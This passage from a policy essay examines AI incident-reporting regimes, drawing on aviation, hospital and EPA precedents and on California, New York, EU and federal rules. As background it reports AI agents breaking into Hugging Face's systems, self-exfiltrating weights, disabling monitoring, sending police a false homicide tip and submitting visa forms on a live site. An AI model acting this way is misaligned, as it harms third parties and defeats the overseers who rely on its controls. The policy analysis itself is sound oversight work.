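Also, NASA's system protects individuals, whereas an AI regulator would mostly deal with companies. The FAA's program for airlines is a closer match. An airline can avoid a fine if it promptly reports an inadvertent violation that the FAA doesn't yet know about, stops it, and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts.

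That program failed badly at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007, Southwest told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor accepted the report but let the airline keep flying the planes until it had inspected them. The planes made more than 1,400 further flights, and some turned out to have cracks. Outsiders learned of the danger only because two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

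### Hospital leaders

For a study published in 2005, Joel Weissman of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues interviewed executives from 203 hospitals in six states about publicity, according to HealthDay. Massachusetts and Colorado required hospitals to report serious errors and released some of the information. Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential, and Georgia and Texas had no mandatory system.

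*Mandatory Error Reporting Discourages Disclosure of Information*, a news story about the survey, reports that 69% of the executives thought public systems discouraged staff from reporting errors within their own hospitals, 79% thought such systems encouraged lawsuits, and 73% expected a mandatory system to have no effect or a negative effect on patient safety. Executives in the states with confidential systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents than those in the states with public ones, according to Relias Media's *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*.

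The concern about internal reporting is especially relevant to AI. If engineers think an honest message to a manager could end up in a press release, the company may learn less about its own failures and so report and repair fewer of them.

The survey is reasonable evidence that hospital executives fear publicity, but weak evidence of how many reports publicity prevents. It records opinions, and executives have an obvious interest in avoiding publicity and lawsuits. More than 90% said their hospitals would report serious injuries to the state, while far fewer said they would report moderate or minor ones, but nobody checked these answers against what the hospitals did. California Healthline's *Most Hospitals Do Not Support Mandated Medical Error Reporting Systems* also notes that executives in states with mandatory reporting supported openness more than those in states without it. Experience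 may have eased their fears, though those states may have differed in other ways.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine for a violation it finds itself if it discloses the violation within 21 days of discovery, corrects it (generally within 60 days) and takes steps to prevent another. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. A company cannot use the policy if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the same facility within the past three years.

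In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) found that facilities that committed to monitor themselves under the policy went on to have, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators gave them less attention. They found this improvement among facilities with clean records but found no evidence of it among those with poor records. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to monitor themselves had improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

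The companies chose to take part, so some may already have decided to improve. Still, the finding about facilities with poor records suggests that an AI authority should not be equally lenient with every developer. The EPA's three-year rule is a useful model, and it fits the earlier proposal to give a developer only one private repair period for each underlying cause.

The violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy were typically relatively minor and often concerned paperwork. Companies were most likely to come forward when they feared getting caught, as the reporting model predicts. The Society of Environmental Journalists noted that only a tiny percentage of companies had shown interest, and questioned whether the policy should keep information about potentially serious pollution from the public.

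### What AI laws require developers to report

In California, developers usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer does not have to explain the cause or propose a repair, so a report could comply without giving officials enough information to judge what needs fixing.

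Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymized summary of them in 2027. Officials can still share reports within government, and the reporting section doesn't stop the Attorney General from using one as evidence against the developer that filed it.

California's law already resembles the policy of confidentiality for honest developers and publicity for the rest, since the state keeps reports out of the public record but can sue a developer that fails to file one. But the law mostly covers incidents in which people have died, been injured or suffered a catastrophe. Journalists and victims would probably notice those anyway, so confidentiality adds little. Confidentiality would matter more for failures that outsiders are unlikely to notice, but developers don't have to report most of these, and they didn't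 have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

From January 2027, New York will require developers to report much the same kinds of incident within 72 hours of learning of one or having good reason to believe it occurred. Because good reason to believe is enough, it is harder for a developer to delay by calling its investigation unfinished. New York may also adopt rules on publication after incidents. If those rules named every developer that filed a report, they would recreate the first policy in the example, under which the developer stays silent. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois also has incident-reporting rules. The state's yearly audits might uncover unreported incidents.

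The EU covers more kinds of harm. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay, including serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They must also tell the AI Office about possible corrective measures, so the report can be the start of a repair. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report:

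- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights elsewhere
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The AI Office must keep the incident information it receives confidential. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but EU law does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

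The US federal government has also begun to ask for incident reports. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill out failed to load. A White House task force then told developers to immediately report any incident involving their models and promptly repair the damage.

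Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance soon afterward. It covers near misses and "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that defeat its operator's safeguards, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. These steps closely resemble the terms of a good corrective order, but developers are free to ignore them.

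### Proposals to widen the duty

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. It proposed that developers monitor such models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

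A reporting rule with OpenAI's wording would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in and the break-in that followed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package. It would probably not cover the visa applications, since the model submitted a form on a public website without breaking into anything. It would also not cover an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring, because no third party would be involved. The federal definition covers such failures better.

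The monitoring duty may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it would make it harder for developers to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that similar requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if they applied to more companies. The current revenue threshold largely addresses this concern, as long as legislators keep it for the expensive duties.

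GovAI's brief recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to plan repairs, and the authority would check that they had carried them out. The brief also suggests piloting "safe harbors", which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

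The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others likewise advises California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also describes the choice of how officials sort reports as an early decision that will shape the system for years. Sorting matters more if California includes near misses, since officials could receive hundreds of trivial reports and overlook one like OpenAI's in May.

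On November 18, California's government published its own proposals for the legislature. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

A shutdown power would fill a serious gap, but it could discourage the reports that California wants. A developer that expected a report to lead to the shutdown of its main product would expect to lose far more than $25 million, the cost at which the developer in the example stops reporting. The law could reduce this problem by reserving shutdowns for continuing dangers and letting developers keep operating while they make repairs if they have already contained the failure. It should also set much larger penalties for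 hiding an incident that would have justified a shutdown.

Safe harbors need limits too. Hoefer notes that a candid report can show what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help other developers. A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other records. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes pairing safe harbors with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and having independent auditors help detect it. Without such penalties, a developer could claim protection by filing a vague report.

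### The case against secrecy

Confidential reports can leave victims unaware of the danger. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. They criticized the delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew. A duty to tell victims quickly would have shortened the delay by only a few days, while better monitoring could have shortened it by weeks. But even a few days matter if the victim is a company with an intruder in its systems, which is another reason to exempt notices to victims from any promise of confidentiality.

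Other developers also need warnings, as the TWA crash showed, but they can get them without publicity. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but says the details of how it works are unclear. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting information promptly to those who can act on it. But a developer may hesitate to describe its worst mistakes to competitors that could use them to win its customers. An authority could instead remove the developer's name and send the technical details to all developers.

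Anonymity is hard to preserve in such a small industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to meet California's definition of a frontier developer in late January 2026, and OpenAI was the only large one. Readers of an anonymized report could often guess which company it described. If the state removed enough detail to prevent this, other developers would learn little from the report.

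Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the regulator. In the Southwest case, the regulator accepted the company's report and then failed to protect the public. Publicity seems to have made US bank regulators act sooner, and similar pressure might be useful for an AI authority. Customers deciding whether to install a developer's agents on their own networks also have a legitimate interest in knowing that the developer's agents have escaped.

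These objections justify limiting secrecy, but not naming every developer as soon as it reports. In the example, a developer would still report if later publicity cost it less than $12.2 million. The authority could therefore publish the name, the cause and the test results once an assessor had confirmed the repair, and credit the developer for reporting. The confidential period should end at a fixed deadline, as it does for US auditors, so that a developer gains nothing by delaying the repair. The authority could also let a legislative auditor inspect the confidential files while repairs were under way. If this publicity still discouraged reports, the authority could omit the name and publish only the technical account.

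### Better chances of detection

Raising p, the chance that the authority discovers a hidden failure, encourages reporting under every policy. In September, GovAI noted that the public had learned about recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies' own disclosures, victims and government evaluators. When an agent stays inside its developer's network, there is no outside victim to detect it. In the example, if the authority can find out only through an employee's tip, and the chance of one is 5%, hiding the failure costs the developer about $5.6 million on average, so the developer hides it. If an outside auditor has a separate 10% chance of finding the failure, p rises to 14.5% and hiding it costs about $16.1 million, so the developer reports it.

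SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who warn the Attorney General or federal authorities about certain dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, the protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice an agent using an improvised message board might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

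Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that developers need not report the specifics of a catastrophic risk until harm has occurred, so the burden of warning the government earlier falls on the vaguely defined group of employees the law protects. A better law would protect any employee or contractor who reported an incident in good faith. If such a report also ended the developer's chance to report confidentially, managers would have a reason to report first.

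Members of the public can already report incidents through a portal run by Cal OES, California's Office of Emergency Services. But few victims will know which model attacked them. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, along with rules on which data developers must preserve. A legislature could also penalize a developer as heavily for deleting required logs as for hiding an incident. Otherwise, a developer could hide an incident by deleting the logs and face a smaller penalty.

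Some incidents have no frontier developer that could report them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models on local machines to power a worm that adapted as it spread. The creator of such a worm would not file an incident report, and the company that released the model might never learn that anyone had used it. Matias and Zhang call for incident reporting that does not depend on AI companies coming forward.
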